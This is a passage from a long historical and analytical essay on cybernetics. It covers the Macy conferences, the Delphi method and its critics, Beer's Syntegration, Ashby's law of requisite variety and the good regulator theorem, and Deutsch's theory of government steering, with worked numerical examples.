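Attendance was by invitation, and the organisers looked for people who had already worked across disciplines. The regular members included Wiener, the mathematician John von Neumann, the psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie, Mead, Bateson and, at first, Lewin. Guests joined for particular sessions. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, chaired all ten meetings and had to make sure that discussion crossed disciplines. No other Macy series had such a diverse membership or was harder to keep together.

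The foundation also published transcripts of the meetings from 1949 to 1952, interruptions included, so people who had not attended could follow an argument before its author had tidied it into a paper. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist from Vienna who had joined the group in 1949, edited the transcripts.

A session from 1950 shows how the format worked. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider presented measurements of how far one can distort speech before listeners stop understanding it. Mead asked whether this was a kind of translation. She said some people think of any other European language as just one more language to learn, but of Hawaiian or Japanese as something quite different. Other members added stories from their own travels. The conversation was interesting but had very little to do with Licklider's graphs. Fremont-Smith's rules encouraged interruptions without any test of whether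 they helped, so McCulloch had to judge when one had gone on too long.

Some participants thought that McCulloch let too much go unchallenged. Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to biology, attended once, found the discussion too diffuse and later described it as vacuous. In 1950 the physiologist Ralph Gerard complained that members had begun by trying out guesses in an "as if" spirit and had then started to talk as though they were established facts. A meeting that protects unfinished ideas from criticism runs this risk, because people get used to an idea by hearing it repeatedly. Wiener and von Neumann had both left the group before its ninth meeting. When McCulloch summed up the points of agreement for the tenth, he thought the most notable was that the members had learned "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves".

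The meetings did spread a vocabulary. Dubberly and Pangaro, two designers writing in the catalogue of the exhibition *Hippie Modernism*, follow the historian Fred Turner in arguing that members took the language of systems and information back to their own fields. But members did not always agree on what the words meant. In a joint interview in 1976, Mead and Bateson complained that Lewin had misunderstood feedback. He had taken it to mean telling a group afterwards what had happened in it, and the word had spread through international conferences in that sense.

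Mead and Bateson's complaint is only half right. If the members of a group hear how their last meeting went and run the next one differently, that is feedback in Wiener's sense too. Many reports change nothing, however, and those are not feedback. Mead and Bateson were also recalling events from thirty years earlier, and Lewin could not answer them. He died in February 1947, after only two of the ten meetings, so the group had little chance to correct him.

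### Who can pass a note to whom

Bavelas spoke about communication in small groups at the Macy meeting of March 1951. At MIT, he and his student Harold Leavitt had seated five men around a table with partitions between them. Each man held a card with several symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that was on all five cards. The men could communicate only by passing written notes through slots, and the experimenters decided which slots were open. In a "circle", each man could write to his two neighbours, while in a "wheel", four men could write only to the fifth.

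The wheel groups made fewer mistakes than the circle groups, and almost all of their members named the man in the middle as their leader. He became leader only because of where he sat. The circle groups had no clear leader, but their members enjoyed the work more.

This experiment supports the founders' view of power better than the offal study does, because the experimenters changed only the communication channels, not the task or the instructions. It also lets us compare other meetings by who can communicate with whom. At a Macy conference, everyone could speak to everyone, under a chairman. Delphi, which RAND developed, works like the wheel groups, with participants communicating through a central coordinator. Beer's Syntegration has no hub. But the experiment's task was tiny and had one right answer, so the wheel groups' better score may not carry over to questions on which the person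 at the center could be wrong.

### Mead's theory of the small conference

Mead thought that such groups could change a whole culture. In *Continuities in Cultural Evolution* (1964), she argued that a "cluster" takes the decisive steps, rather than a lone genius or society at large. By this she meant a small number of people in close contact, at least one of them exceptionally gifted, at a moment when a culture could go more than one way. One of her cases was Manus, off the coast of New Guinea, where the local leader Paliau and the men around him had reorganised village life after the war. If she was right, people who want to influence the future should try to create such clusters.

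*The Small Conference* (1968), by Margaret Mead and the photographer Paul Byers, describes a form that such meetings might take. The participants spend several days together, and everyone takes part, with no audience. They come as whole people who eat together as well as debate. Byers photographed conferences to study the glances and postures that a transcript leaves out.

The Macy Foundation's own record is a problem for Mead's theory. The foundation used much the same format for about 160 conferences, including some on liver injury that few people remember as a cultural turning point, so the format alone cannot explain why the cybernetics series became famous. Perhaps the members were unusual, or the war had produced ideas that were about to spread anyway. Mead's theory also requires a gifted person and the right moment, which could explain the difference. But observers usually recognise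 both only afterwards, so the theory is hard to use for planning and nearly impossible to refute.

### Wiener declines

Mead and Bateson urged Wiener to apply cybernetics to the problems of society. He refused, explaining in his 1948 book that he shared their sense of urgency but thought their hopes were false.

His first reason was that the data series are too short. The statistics behind his predictor need long runs of observations under constant conditions, and social conditions do not stay constant. He saw little use in combining steel industry figures from before and after the Bessemer process, which made steel cheap. With n independent observations, an estimate of a weak correlation is uncertain by about 1/√n, so ten thousand readings bring the uncertainty down to 0.01. If a business cycle takes ten years, a century contains only ten, and the uncertainty is about 0.3, as large as many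 effects an economist might look for. Recording prices every minute does not help much, because it adds readings but no new business cycles.

Wiener's predictor lost its small advantage from one recorded flight to the next, and two decades of a nation's history differ from each other far more than those flights did.

His second reason was that social scientists affect what they study. An astronomer cannot disturb a star by looking at it, but an investigation of the stock market may well upset the market. Anthropologists alter the communities where they live, and their own values influence what they notice. Wiener concluded that social scientists would have to keep relying on judgement and narrative for much of their work.

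### Putting the observer inside

Second-order cybernetics, which came later, was in effect a reply to this second reason. Its supporters started from the premise that the observer cannot stand outside a social system. Mead took an early step when she suggested that a society for systems research should study itself. According to Dubberly and Pangaro, the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby asked her afterwards whether she meant that "we should apply our principles to ourselves". In 1968 she made the same proposal to the American Society for Cybernetics. Bateson thought the idea was in Wiener's work from the beginning. He said that an engineer studies a box with an input and an output, whereas Wiener studied the whole circuit, including the person studying it.

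The usual definitions come from von Foerster, who called first-order cybernetics the science of observed systems and second-order cybernetics the science of observing systems. He took from the British cybernetician Gordon Pask a distinction that matters more for questions of power. An observer may enter a system by stipulating either the system's purpose or his own. If he stipulates his own, he is responsible for what he does, because he can no longer present his choice of goal as a fact about the system. A planner who says that "the economy requires" lower wages is hiding his own purpose in a description of the economy.

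That is a good reason to ask organisers what they want. It does not, however, answer Wiener's first objection, because admitting that one is part of the system does not lengthen the data series. Some supporters also drew too much from the idea. Humberto Maturana, a Chilean biologist, wrote that anything said is said by an observer, and Dubberly and Pangaro present this as the first step of an argument leading inevitably to the conclusion that there is only subjectivity. But others can still check one observer's claim. For example, anyone can compare an expert's harvest forecast with the actual harvest in September.

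The Macy Foundation gave the proposal something like a trial. Between 1954 and 1960 it held five conferences on group processes, with Bateson and Bavelas among the participants. The participants regularly commented on their own behaviour as a group, and joked that they all had a disease called interdisciplinitis. Their remarks indicate how they saw their meetings, but nobody compared the group with a similar one that did not discuss itself.

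### Delphi: estimates without a meeting

Delphi began at RAND around 1950, out of different fears about meetings. People with high rank or strong personalities can dominate a discussion, others will not abandon an opinion they have stated in public, and irrelevant talk takes up much of the time. Norman Dalkey, Olaf Helmer and their colleagues had experts exchange views without meeting. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describe their aim as the most reliable consensus a group of experts can give. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, names three features of the method, which are anonymous answers, controlled feedback over several rounds, and a statistical summary as the group's answer.

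Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a version of Delphi with four questionnaires. Suppose the question is what year a machine will come into use. Each expert answers alone. The director then sends everybody a summary that includes the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers). Anyone whose answer lies outside this range can revise or defend it. The director passes the arguments on without names, and the experts answer again. In the laboratory, RAND could isolate people even when they shared a room. A photograph with INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment* shows participants sitting in separate cubicles.

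Daye (2018) finds that the design of the Delphi method kept changing between 1948 and 1968, but not through steady methodological progress. The RAND researchers used the word "feedback" from early on, but it is easier to show that Delphi resembles cybernetics than that it drew on the Macy group's work.

### The bombing study

Dalkey and Helmer first tried the method in 1951 on a question about nuclear war. They asked seven experts to think like a Soviet planner, choose targets in the United States, and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce American arms production by a given amount. The experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electrical engineer. They never met during the five rounds. The researchers gave them summaries of the results and arguments, extra information, and new questions with different assumptions about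 the damage required. Eva Schauerte describes the study in a chapter of Gómez-Venegas's collection *Frictions* (2023).

| | First round | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 50 bombs | 167 bombs |
| Highest estimate | 5,000 bombs | 360 bombs |
| Highest divided by lowest | 100 | about 2.2 |

The report stayed secret for ten years, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The result encouraged Dalkey and Helmer, who expected further rounds to bring the ratio down to 2 or less. But nobody could check the answer without a war. Schauerte also points out that they never explained why they had consulted four economists and only one physicist.

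A panel that knew nothing about bombs could easily converge this much if its members disliked standing out. Suppose each expert moves towards the middle of the group in every new round, with distance measured by ratio, so that 50 and 200 are equally far from 100. Closing just over a third of the remaining distance in each of four revisions would cut the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest from 100 to 2.2.

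However, when people move towards the median without passing it, the panel looks more certain but its median stays the same. A change in the median must therefore have some cause besides this kind of conformity. Dalkey and Helmer expected the median to fall if the rounds continued, which suggests that the experts were also responding to arguments and information. It also means that their answer had not settled when the study stopped.

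### Sackman's objection

RAND itself eventually commissioned a critique of Delphi. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and recommended that governments and companies stop using the conventional method until someone had validated it. Sackman argued that the procedure rewards conformity. Respondents know that the final report will present the median as the best estimate, so when the director sends them the median, he in effect tells them the correct answer. Those who hold out also make another tedious round more likely for everyone.

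Sackman compared Delphi with an experiment that Muzafer Sherif published in the 1930s. A fixed point of light in a dark room seems to drift, and Sherif asked people how far it moved. Alone, they gave widely different answers. After a few rounds in which they could hear one another, they converged on a common figure, although the light had not moved. Sherif could also shift the answers in either direction, for example by telling people that they were underestimating. Sackman noted that Delphi panels converge in about the same number of rounds, and that all their messages pass through a director who could influence their answers in the same way. In Bavelas's terms, the director is at the hub of the wheel, although the published results are presented as the panel's opinion.

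Some Delphi questions do resemble Sherif's light. In one study of future home information services, the first estimates of an average transaction ranged from one cent to 100 dollars. But other questions have answers that anyone can look up. Dalkey reported that accuracy on these generally rose from round to round. Sherif's experiment shows that groups can agree on something that isn't there, but it doesn't show that all agreement is of this kind.

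Comparisons with face-to-face groups had given mixed results by 1974:

| Study | Task | Better result | Sackman's criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell (1966) | 16 short-term economic forecasts | Delphi | The groups that met had no leader and a fixed time for each item |
| Dalkey (1969) | Facts from an almanac | Delphi, but not significantly | Dalkey picked the group leaders at random |
| Farquhar (1970) | A complex software estimate | Face-to-face group | None |

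Sackman's points about the first two studies are fair, because both compared Delphi with a badly run meeting. He was less careful about expertise. He cited research in which housewives and experts gave indistinguishable forecasts, and concluded that expert panels were largely pointless. Yet he also listed three studies in which people with more knowledge, experience or confidence did slightly better. He set these aside because the differences were small or not statistically significant, although small experiments often miss real differences.

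### What later tests found

Fred Woudenberg's review *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991) largely supported Sackman. Woudenberg found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements, and he thought group pressure produced most of the consensus. Later reviewers counted the published experiments and got a more favourable result. Delphi panels did better than the average of people's separate estimates in 12 studies and worse in 2, with 2 ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in 5 studies and worse in 1, with 2 ties. Such counts give a small student experiment the same weight as a large one, and they depend on which experiments were published.

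A larger experiment by Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong (2011) suggests that the advantage is modest. They asked 227 people to estimate ten percentages in groups, using Delphi, face-to-face meetings or one of two other methods. Overall, the methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi matched the face-to-face groups on eight questions and beat them on two, and it was more accurate than averaging separate estimates. The participants still preferred talking in person.

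The kind of feedback the director sends seems to affect the forecasts. In experiments from the 1990s, people who received other people's reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who received only statistics, but their changes were more often improvements. This is what one would expect if people mainly conform to the statistics but learn from the reasons. A director can therefore get a quick consensus by circulating medians, but should circulate arguments and accept more disagreement to get a better estimate.

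### Delphi on television

In West Germany, the systems researcher Helmut Krauch tried to involve the public in expert debate through his television programme *ORAKEL*. He had visited RAND in 1962, and Schauerte traces the programme partly to Delphi. In 1971, a panel of experts debated live in the studio, starting with environmental protection. Selected citizens and a group of scientists could intervene, while viewers telephoned their opinions. Students transferred the answers to punched cards for a computer, and two analysts explained the results on air. Nearly 3,000 calls came in, and some viewers who could not get through broke into the broadcasting room to make themselves heard.

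About 80 per cent of the participants believed that the programme could determine viewers' opinions, and about two-thirds wanted its results to count in policy decisions. The participants had chosen to ring in, so they can hardly represent the country. The producers kept control of the channels, and for the next season they dropped most of the scientists' data over Krauch's protests because they thought it would confuse viewers. Politicians from both main parties doubted that the system added anything to parliamentary democracy.

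### Syntegration: thirty people and no chair

Stafford Beer wanted a meeting in which nobody could occupy such a position. Long after his work in Chile, he described his design in *Beyond Dispute* (1994) as Team Syntegrity, now usually called Syntegration. He based it on the icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, 30 edges and 12 corners.

Each edge stands for a person and each corner for a topic. Five edges meet at every corner, so each topic has a team of five. Every edge joins two corners, so each person sits on two teams. The 30 people therefore fill the 60 seats on the 12 teams. Because the solid looks the same from every corner and along every edge, no participant has a better position than any other.

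The event begins with a question. The participants write down what they think matters, combine these statements into 12 topics, and say which topics they prefer. The organisers then match people to edges as well as they can. Teams at opposite corners share no members, so they can meet at the same time, and all 12 teams can meet once in six sessions. Everyone also serves as a critic on two other teams, commenting on the discussion at set points, and may watch the rest. Each team normally meets three times.

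Beer claimed that about 90 per cent of the information in the group would spread to everyone in three rounds. The geometry makes a figure like this plausible. In a simplified version, all the teams meet at once and people pass on ideas only as team members. A participant raises an idea in both of her teams in the first round. Her colleagues carry it to six more teams in the second, and it can reach all 12 by the third.

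Reaching a team is not the same as influencing it, though. Suppose that each team adopts the average of its members' views, and that each person then carries away the average of her two teams' views. Start with a view that only one team holds, and give it a total weight of 1. By the third round, the weight has spread like this:

| Team | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
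| The original team | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Each of its 5 neighbours | 0 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Each of the next 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| The opposite team | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the view spread evenly, every team would have a share of about 0.08. After three rounds, the original team still has more than three times that share, while half of the other teams have heard little or nothing of the view. This model probably understates the mixing, because real people do not simply average views, and critics and conversations over coffee also carry views between teams. Even so, Beer's percentage describes how far information can travel rather than how much the teams agree.

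The symmetry also applies only among the thirty participants. The sponsor usually chooses whom to invite and the opening question, and decides afterwards whether to act on the results. A company that asks its managers how to close a factory can give them equal places on the icosahedron without letting them discuss whether to close it.

The evidence that Syntegration works comes mostly from case reports by people who designed or sold it, and from participants who said they found it valuable. The reports show that groups of strangers can follow the rules and produce 12 sets of conclusions in a few days. Participants' satisfaction is a poor guide to the quality of those conclusions, since Graefe and Armstrong's participants preferred face-to-face meetings even though these were no more accurate. Nobody seems to have published a proper test, which would randomly assign people to a Syntegration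 or a well-chaired conference on the same question and later compare how their forecasts or plans turned out.

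## What a controller must be able to do: Ashby's law

The director of a Delphi panel can pass on only as many arguments as he has time to read. W. Ross Ashby, the psychiatrist who asked Mead whether cyberneticians should apply their principles to themselves, stated limits of this sort as a theorem. He called it the law of requisite variety and set it out in his 1956 textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Variety is the number of distinguishable states a system can be in, or the number of different responses it can make. A regulator, or controller, is the part of a system that acts to keep some quantity within limits. Ashby's law gives the least variation that a regulator must let through, however well it is designed.

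### The table game

Ashby derived the law from a game between two players, D for disturbance and R for regulator. *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety*, an online commentary on the book, quotes the rules. The players use a table of outcomes. D chooses a row, and R sees that choice before choosing a column. The outcome is the cell where the row and column meet.

Suppose R is a lock-keeper on a canal and D is the weather. A storm may raise the water by any whole number of inches from 1 to 12, so there are 12 possible disturbances. The keeper sees the size of the flood and then picks one of three gate settings, which lower the water by 0, 1 or 2 inches. He wants the canal to end at the same level after every storm. By using each setting once, he can bring floods of 1, 2 and 3 inches to the same level, an inch above normal. He can't bring a 4-inch flood down to that level. If he chooses the settings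 as well as he can, the canal ends at one of four levels, 1, 4, 7 or 10 inches above normal.

No other set of three responses would do better. When the keeper meets two different floods with the same setting, they end at different levels. Any one level can therefore take in at most one flood per setting, or three in all, so 12 floods need at least four levels:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

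Ashby preferred to measure variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Variety is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. The lock-keeper faces about 3.58 bits of disturbance and has about 1.58 bits of response, so at least 2 bits, or four outcomes, remain. He would need 12 settings to hold the canal at a single level, which illustrates Ashby's statement that only variety can destroy variety.

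The formula gives a minimum, which a regulator may be unable to reach if it lacks the right responses, even if it has many. In one of Ashby's tables, D has nine moves and R has three, so the minimum is three outcomes, but the cells are arranged so that R cannot get below five.

Reducing the number of outcomes also does not always make them better. If the gates lowered the water by 0, 4 or 8 inches, the canal would again end at four levels, but these would be 1, 2, 3 and 4 inches, and the town would be much drier. With the smaller gates, a keeper who left them set to lower the water by 2 inches all year would produce 12 different levels, with an average of 4.5 inches. The keeper who adjusted them to produce only four levels would have a higher average, 5.5 inches.

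### When the count misleads

The derivation assumes that under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Ashby knew that this often fails, and illustrated it with a puzzle. A butler expects one of three guests. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B, so two drinks are enough for three guests. If one response can bring as many as k disturbances to the same outcome, the minimum number of outcomes falls to the number of disturbances divided by k times the number of responses. With k = 2, the lock-keeper could hope for two levels instead of four. A reservoir upstream that evened out small differences between storms would help him in this way without any action on his part.

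*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an encyclopedia entry, uses a bacterium as a counterexample to Ashby's phrase. The bacterium has only two actions, moving about at random more or less, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. This refutes the phrase more than the theorem, because any place with food will do for the bacterium, so many different situations lead to the same acceptable outcome. The bacterium also acts repeatedly, and two actions over ten steps make 1,024 possible sequences, so counting the actions a regulator has at one moment may badly understate what it can do over time.

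R also has to find out what D has done. Ashby therefore restated the law in terms of communication, saying that a regulator cannot do more than its channel of information allows. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its movements by a million bits a day. His intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the ten million he would need for complete regulation. He can dictate at most 360,000 bits of orders in a twelve-hour day. These limits are a reason to let his units act on their own, but only to the extent that all these enemy movements matter to him.

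Someone has to decide which differences matter before anyone can count them. A tax office, for example, may distinguish three kinds of household or three million. *Ashby's law of requisite variety* makes the same point about variables in general, which an observer picks out with a goal in mind. The theorem itself is arithmetic and, as Ashby noted, owes nothing to experiment. No experiment can therefore overturn it, and people can only dispute whether a given table describes a given country.

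### The homeostat

In 1948, eight years before the textbook, Ashby finished the homeostat, a machine that found its own responses. He built it from four surplus Royal Air Force bomb-control units, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *W. Ross Ashby*.

Each unit had a magnet that could swing to either side. The magnet's position set the current that the unit sent to the other three, and the currents that came back from them pushed the magnet. A nudge to one unit therefore travelled through all four and returned. Under some settings the swings died away, and under others they grew. When a magnet went outside its limits, a switch in that unit moved to another of its 25 positions, which changed the strength and direction of the incoming currents' effect. Ashby had taken the values from a table of random numbers, so the new setting was no more likely to work than the old one. If the magnet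 was still outside its limits a few seconds later, the switch moved again. Once all four magnets stayed within limits, the switching stopped. The four switches together had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations, and nothing in the design specified which of them were stable. Ashby could reverse a connection between two units, and the machine would settle again after some erratic swings.

Ashby called this ability ultrastability. It needs a fast loop, in which the magnets push one another, and a slow loop that changes the settings when the fast one fails. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which applies Ashby's ideas to AI agents, describes a slow loop that also revises the acceptable limits, which Ashby had fixed in the homeostat.

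Pickering made the homeostat a central example in his book *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010). Each unit's environment is the other three units, which are just as active as it is. No unit has a model of the others. They act on one another and adjust until they reach an arrangement in which all four are stable. Pickering contrasts this with a more familiar attitude in science and engineering, that of trying to know a thing completely and then dominate it. On his reading, the homeostat shows how to get along with a world too complex to know. It gives control without mastery, because it keeps its balance in a way that not even its builder knew beforehand.

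That describes the mechanism well, but mastery had moved to its designer. Ashby chose the four units, wired them together and decided what counted as balance. Like the women in Lewin's decision groups, the units reached a goal in their own way, but someone else had set it.

The number of trials a blind search needs also grows very quickly with the number of parts. Suppose each part of a machine has an even chance of landing on a workable setting at each trial, and all the parts must be right at once. Four parts need 16 trials on average, and 20 parts need more than a million. If each part can keep a good setting while the others keep changing, 20 parts working one after another need only about 40 trials. Ashby used a calculation of this kind to argue that a brain must consist of parts that settle largely independently. Failed trials also did little harm in the homeostat, because a bad setting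 only meant a few seconds of swinging magnets. If a country searched blindly for a way to distribute grain, each failed trial would leave people hungry.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

The homeostat contained nothing that people would ordinarily call a model of its surroundings. But Ashby and Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, later argued that any regulator that is both successful and simple must model the system it regulates. The title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), has become one of the best-known slogans in cybernetics. They thought the result could be the basis for a theoretical neurology, since a brain that regulates well would have to model its environment.

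Their set-up is close to the table game. The system takes states s with fixed probabilities. The regulator answers with a response r, perhaps partly by chance, and r and s together determine an outcome z. The regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and grows as the outcomes spread out. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator is a mapping h from states to responses, meaning it always gives the same response to the same state.

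To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator, in some state, sometimes picks a response leading to outcome z₁ and sometimes one leading to a different outcome, z₂. It could instead always pick the response leading to whichever outcome is more common overall. That would make the outcomes more uneven and lower their entropy, which is impossible if the regulator was already optimal. So all the responses it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* explains that mixing them is therefore unnecessary complexity, and that one can keep a single response for each state and drop the rest.

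So "model" here means only a consistent rule. The butler's rule of sherry for Mr A and Mr C and gin for Mrs B qualifies, although it does not distinguish the two men or predict what any guest will do next. *good regulator theorem* (2021) makes the same objection by comparison with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In that field, a table of the best action for each state is called a policy, and a model is something that can predict the next state. Even a valve rusted in one position is a model in Conant and Ashby's sense if that position happens to be the best one.

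Conant and Ashby themselves acknowledged that other regulators may be just as successful without being models, though these are more complicated than necessary. In the post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, AI alignment researcher johnswentworth (2023) adds that the proof concerns only behaviour. It shows that an optimal regulator without needless randomness acts as if it first worked out the state of the system and then responded, but it does not show that any such step happens inside the regulator.

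The word "good" is also a problem. A commenter on *fixing the good regulator theorem* imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tries to clean them will succeed on some days and fail on others. One that does nothing gets full streets every day, so it counts as better because its results have lower entropy. Another commenter replies that a "good" regulator is one that keeps things regular, and that Conant and Ashby had defined success in just this way. By that definition they were not mistaken, but it does not help people who quote the slogan to show how to run an organisation, because they want desirable results, not just consistent ones.

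johnswentworth's repair explains when a regulator really does need a model. Suppose that the butler hears about a guest a week ahead and takes notes, and learns only on the day whether he has to pour a drink, arrange the seating or find a lost coat. If every difference between guests matters for one task or another, the best notes contain everything that he could find out about the guest. The need for a model then comes from the range of tasks that may turn up. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no model in sight. They move the model to the onlooker, who can interpret a successful regulator as if it had one.

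In May 2026 the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* published a re-examination by Bradly Alicea, Morgan Hough, Amanda Nelson and Jesse Parent. Their institute summarises it in JOPRO's *Royal Society Philosophical Transactions A* (2026). The researchers treat the link between regulator and system as a compressed picture of the whole system, the kind AI researchers call a world model. They add another internal model that watches the system and supervises the loop. They rely on one-to-one mappings, in which each state has its own response. The 1970 proof does not guarantee such mappings, since the butler's rule gives two guests the same drink. They also report that some physical systems are hard to reconcile with the idea of a regulator tightly matched to its system when conditions are uneven or unfamiliar. They therefore claim only that a good regulator "may" provide a world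 model.

Another argument in the 1970 paper is quoted less often but bears more directly on steering. Conant and Ashby called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior". A cow's brain makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools, but this mechanism can act only after the cooling has happened. If icy air is blown past the cow, a thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without first falling, because the skin has already signalled the cold. Feedback from errors always leaves some error, as the helmsman found when he settled at d/g. A regulator can do better if it uses information about the causes of trouble as well as the results, but it then needs a channel to carry that information.

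### From the law to the distribution of power

Admirers of Ashby, including Stafford Beer, who based his plans for Chile's economy on the law, conclude from it that control of a society must be spread among many people. A regulator with too few responses cannot hold outcomes steady. They argue that a society produces more kinds of disturbance than any central office has responses, but that many people have enough responses between them.

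A central office can produce many different responses from one simple rule. A tax of one fifth of income, for example, gives a different bill for every income. Offices use rules like this all the time, so it isn't obvious that they lack responses, but they do lack information. The tax rule takes account only of what the form records, so a farmer whose barn has burned down gets the wrong bill if the form has no box for fires. A better version of the premise is that people near a disturbance know things about it that nobody has sent to the centre.

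A government usually needs to keep outcomes tolerable rather than hold them steady. The lock-keeper with the larger gates leaves four different levels after the storms, but if the banks stand five inches above normal, all four are safe, and three responses are enough for 12 disturbances. Anyone who applies the law to a ministry should first say which outcomes the ministry must tell apart, because its supporters and critics often disagree about this.

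Spreading control does add responses. Three local offices with three responses each have 27 combinations, but they must also avoid interfering with one another. If three helmsmen each correct 0.8 of the same error without knowing about the others, their combined gain is 2.4. Any one of them alone would steady the ship, but a gain above 2 makes the swings grow. Local control works best where each person deals with a different part of the problem, and many public problems, such as a shortage of foreign currency, cannot be divided that way.

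Even if this argument holds, it establishes only where the responses must be and leaves open who chooses the goal. In his textbook, Ashby asked how far a dictator can control a country, and answered that by his law Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He added that the future would have to test whether this was true. He then considered a controller, C, who sets the target, and a regulator, R, who obeys. If R regulates perfectly, C has complete control over the outcome. C needs about 1.58 bits to pick one of three targets, no matter how many disturbances R has to deal with. A dictator with capable and obedient officials is in C's position, so one man-power measures only what he could have regulated by himself.

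The law is therefore compatible with a state in which thousands of local managers improvise freely to meet a quota they had no part in setting. People who want citizens to control their government could also use the law to argue for more channels, such as courts, local councils and a free press, since an election between two parties sends the government only one bit from the voters. That is very little information with which to correct a state that does thousands of different things. But a ruler could equally conclude from the law that he should close those channels to have fewer disturbances to deal with.

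### Three ways out

In *nice way and nasty way* (December 2026), a sketch for a "cybernetic theory of history", Dan Davies sees three options for a controller when the system it controls becomes more complicated: become smarter, make the system simpler, or give up trying to control it at that level of detail. He states Ashby's law more strongly than Ashby did, requiring the controller to be at least as complex as the system. But a thermostat is much simpler than the house it heats, and needs only enough responses for the temperature changes that matter. Davies's options do not depend on his wording, because each corresponds to one term in Ashby's inequality: a controller can raise the variety of its responses, lower the variety of the disturbances, or accept more variety in the outcomes.

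Davies says the first option may be impossible, and the lock-keeper cannot always add nine more gate settings. He admits that simplifying the system sounds stupid, but he does not dismiss it, and he identifies it with industrialisation. A factory that makes every bolt to one standard no longer needs fitters who can cope with a thousand different ones. States also simplify when they impose a single currency or system of weights. A central office with too few responses can therefore keep control by changing the society until those responses are enough. This possibility is the largest gap in the argument for decentralisation.

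Mead's separate condiments were an example of the third option, because the cooks gave up control of the seasoning but still decided what there was to eat. The identical balanced plate would have simplified the cook's work without making the diners' tastes any more alike, so it only resembles the second option. Diners would have left the food they didn't want on their plates, and the cook might not have counted it.

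## Steering a state: Deutsch, Chile and the Soviet Union

Karl Deutsch, a political scientist from Prague who had worked alongside Wiener at MIT, turned cybernetics into a general theory of government in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). He proposed that students of politics pay less attention to a government's muscles, such as its army and police, and more to its nerves, the channels through which it learns what is happening and decides what to do.

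Deutsch wrote that power is in a sense "the ability to afford not to learn". The captain of a tanker in a narrow channel can hold course and ignore the fishing boats, because their skippers have to watch the tanker and get out of its way. Similarly, a company that employs everyone in a town can keep its wages unchanged and let the town adjust.

Someone who tampers with a helmsman's compass has power because he controls what another person learns, whereas Deutsch's powerful actor doesn't need to learn anything himself. Not needing to learn also puts him in danger, because a captain who has never had to give way may not know how to when he meets a rock. Deutsch thought governments could decline by using their power to protect old policies while they stopped taking in the news that should have changed them.

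### Load, lag, gain and lead

Deutsch judged how well a government steers by four quantities, two of which already appear in the helmsman's formula.

| Quantity | Meaning | Effect on the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Load | How much and how fast the situation changes | Lowers it |
| Lag | The delay between news and the response to it | Lowers it |
| Gain | The size of the correction for a given error | Raises it up to a point, then lowers it |
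| Lead | How far ahead of the latest news the government aims | Raises it if the forecast is accurate |

In 1971, Chile's socialist government began work on a computer network to regulate the industries it had nationalised. Before the network existed, officials received statistics on the economy with a lag of about six months, according to *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, Medina's (2006) detailed history of the network.

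Suppose a ministry with this lag wants flour deliveries to keep pace with demand. Demand rises by 2,000 tonnes a month, which is the load. Each month the ministry raises deliveries by a fraction of the latest reported shortage, and that fraction is the gain. With news six months old, the gain must be below about 0.24, or the shortage will swing without settling. At a cautious gain of 0.1, the shortage settles at 2,000 ÷ 0.1, or 20,000 tonnes. If the news were only one month old, the ministry could safely correct more strongly, with a gain of 0.5, and the shortage would settle at 4,000 tonnes.

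Lead can reduce the shortage further. By the time the six-month-old figures arrive, demand is 12,000 tonnes higher than they show, so the ministry must aim 12,000 tonnes above them just to meet current demand. If it forecasts the rise correctly and adds 2,000 tonnes every month without waiting for reports, it can eliminate the shortage. But if families then switch from bread to potatoes, it will fill its warehouses with unwanted flour.

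These quantities measure how well a government pursues a goal, so a regime that confiscates grain quickly and accurately would score highly. Deutsch knew that governments also have to find new goals and policies. Powell (1985), in *An Analysis of Congressional Process*, made a first attempt to model the US Congress using Deutsch's theory, including the "creative intelligence function", the ability to invent and carry out new policies when conditions change. This ability is much harder to quantify than a delay.

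### Beer's viable system model

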